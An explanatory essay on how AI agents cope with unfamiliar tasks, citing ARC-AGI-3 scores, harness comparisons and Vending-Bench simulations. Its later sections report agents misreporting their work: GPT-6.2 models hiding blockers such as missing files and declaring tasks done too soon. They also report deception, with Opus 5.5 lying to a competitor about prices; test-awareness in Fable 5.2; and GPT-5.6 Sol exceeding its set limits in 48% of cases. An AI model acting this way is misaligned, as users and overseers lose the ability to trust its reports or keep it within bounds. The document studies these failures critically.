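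The driving models had a similar gap, partly because they had to turn words into movement. That can't explain the bandit player's gap, because the player only has to name a lever.

### Games without instructions

The clearest recent test of agents in unfamiliar situations is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains the series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the earlier versions were static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Each puzzle was unique so that memorised answers would not help.

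Language models did badly at first on the ARC-AGI-3 games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best system in a preview of the games scored 12.58%. It was a convolutional network, an older design for processing images, trained by reinforcement learning. More than 1,200 people played the same preview and completed most of their games. On the full benchmark, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

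Within months the leading models had almost perfect scores. These are some of the results that ARC Prize lists for models added between July and November 2026:

| Model | Month | Still puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Games (ARC-AGI-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
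| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

GPT-5.6 solved more than nine in ten of the static puzzles but scored under 8% on the games. It could evidently find a rule when it was given the evidence, but not when it had to collect the evidence itself. All these models had broad pretraining, so that alone can't explain why some score 3% and others 100%. The differences probably come from model size, post-training and the software around the model.

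The software that runs a model as an agent, called a harness, makes a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
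|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did well at every level of effort when its earlier reasoning was available, but without that reasoning it missed more than a third of the available score even at maximum effort. An agent that loses track of what it has learned about a new situation has to relearn it or act on incomplete notes.

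The harness may also account for part of the jump between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. OpenAI published an article about this in July, *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. GPT-5.6's 7.78% probably came from the Standard harness. If so, it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, which is still eight times as high.

ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public who weren't chosen for their skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

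This is strong evidence that a broadly pretrained model can learn an unfamiliar system from little experience. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. Instead, it found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. In these games, at least, models show little sign of the gap that Schmied and colleagues found between knowing what to do and doing it.

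The games are still much simpler than most work. Their rules never change, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. An agent playing them also has nobody to report to, so a perfect score doesn't show whether it would admit to being stuck.

### Recovering by testing and searching

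Optimists about agents argue that compounding errors matter less than the arithmetic suggests, because an agent can test its assumptions and look for another approach. ARC Prize's recordings support this. In one maze game, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run its own code. Astra wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. A wrong assumption about the patrols would soon have led to a failed prediction.

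Other developers have built this kind of checking into the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes Retrodict, an agent that must show a proposed rule explains everything recorded so far before it makes another move. Another entry, Tycho, can build a program that simulates the game, then test it by trying to prove it wrong. Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July, before GPT-6 came out. But its developers could study those games in advance, so this is weaker evidence than a score on games they hadn't seen.

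Pretraining can also help when a new situation resembles an old one. OpenAI's article cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the web has plenty of advice about the original, so it may have been mostly familiar to the model. GPT-5.6, a model of the same generation, scored under 8% on games designed to resemble nothing in particular.

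Some of the difficulty in ARC-AGI-3 may also come from reading the pictures. To investigate this, *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the games in short strings of text and gave them to Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model fails because it misreads the screen, testing its theories more carefully may not help.

Testing works best when mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. An ARC game responds to every move, and a wasted move only lowers the score. But if an agent uses February's sales because the March file is missing, it may find nothing in its later work that contradicts the total. To catch the mistake, it would have to check the dates in the file unprompted or treat the missing file as a warning.

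### A year of running a vending machine

Mistakes take longer to show in a simulated business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job was easy, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot about orders, or got stuck in loops that had little to do with the business, and they rarely recovered. When a delivery was late, the delay itself was minor, and the trouble came from what the model did after assuming that the goods had arrived.

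Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version. A model starts with $500, has one simulated year, and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages in that time. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods, deliveries may be late, and a trusted supplier may go out of business. Customers can demand refunds at any time. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages:

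| Model | Developer | Balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the earlier deterioration. They are also good at getting low prices, by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. This supports the optimists, because a person whose supplier went bankrupt would also look for another. However, Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5. The leaderboard also doesn't compare models with a competent shopkeeper, only with one another.

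A bank balance also shows little about how an agent dealt with a setback. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger vending simulation, makes this point about final outcomes in general. In one run, a supplier refused to give Opus 5.5 a discount. Opus then falsely told a competitor that its current supplier charged the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them, so the lie raised Opus's score. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

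*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which knew it was in a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a set-up, and it treated customers' complaints as part of the test. It was partly right, because the designers had planned these events. But it bargained weakly, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and finished 12th.

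Fable 5.2's suspicion may not have caused its cautious orders, but the case shows an unusual way pretraining can affect behaviour in rare situations. The model had read about the test in pretraining, so events meant to surprise it were familiar, but this didn't help it run the business. The same suspicion could be harmful outside a simulation, where a supplier's bankruptcy is usually real.

### Obstacles that agents don't mention

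An agent that can't get past an obstacle can still be useful if it tells the user. OpenAI tested for this before releasing GPT-6.2 in November 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

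GPT-6.2 also has the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, so it is at least as good as its predecessor at working out an unfamiliar game. But in some tests it is worse at reporting that it couldn't do part of a job, so improvement in one skill doesn't guarantee improvement in the other.

Secondhand reports can mislead readers about the size of the change. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a headline from The New Stack that the model is "twice as likely to hide coding failures", and points out that the headline doesn't name the comparison. A doubling from 1% to 2% would matter much less to most users than one from 20% to 40%.

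An invented example shows how such omissions can make an agent's reports of success less reliable even as it completes more tasks. Suppose 100 tasks each contain an obstacle. An older agent gets past 60 of them, reports 36 failures and wrongly presents 4 tasks as finished. A newer agent gets past 80, reports 12 failures and wrongly presents 8 as finished. The newer agent's reports of success are wrong 9% of the time (8 of 88), compared with 6% (4 of 64) for the older one. Users who check less because the newer agent seems more capable would miss more of these failures.

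OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. This is encouraging because such instructions can only help if the model is able to identify the obstacle, so in at least some cases the model must have detected the obstacle but not reported it. The instructions are also easy to add, though a developer who builds a different agent on the same model would need to add and test similar ones.

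It is less clear why the models leave obstacles out. One possible cause is that training gives agents no credit for honestly reporting failure, similar to the incentive that leads chat assistants to guess. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early users complained about a related fault, in which the models got stuck in unproductive loops or declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI believes that some reviewers missed last-minute improvements to the models.

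An agent can also respond to an obstacle by exceeding its authority. On its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it stays within its set limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, crossed those limits in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, though zero failures would support a failure rate below 1% only if the test had about 300 cases or more.

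An agent that stays within its limits will sometimes have to leave a job unfinished, so honest reporting matters more. If it needs March's figures but has no permission to open the folder they are in, it should stop and tell the user. A test that checks only for forbidden actions would give the same mark to an agent that did this and to one that quietly used February's figures instead.
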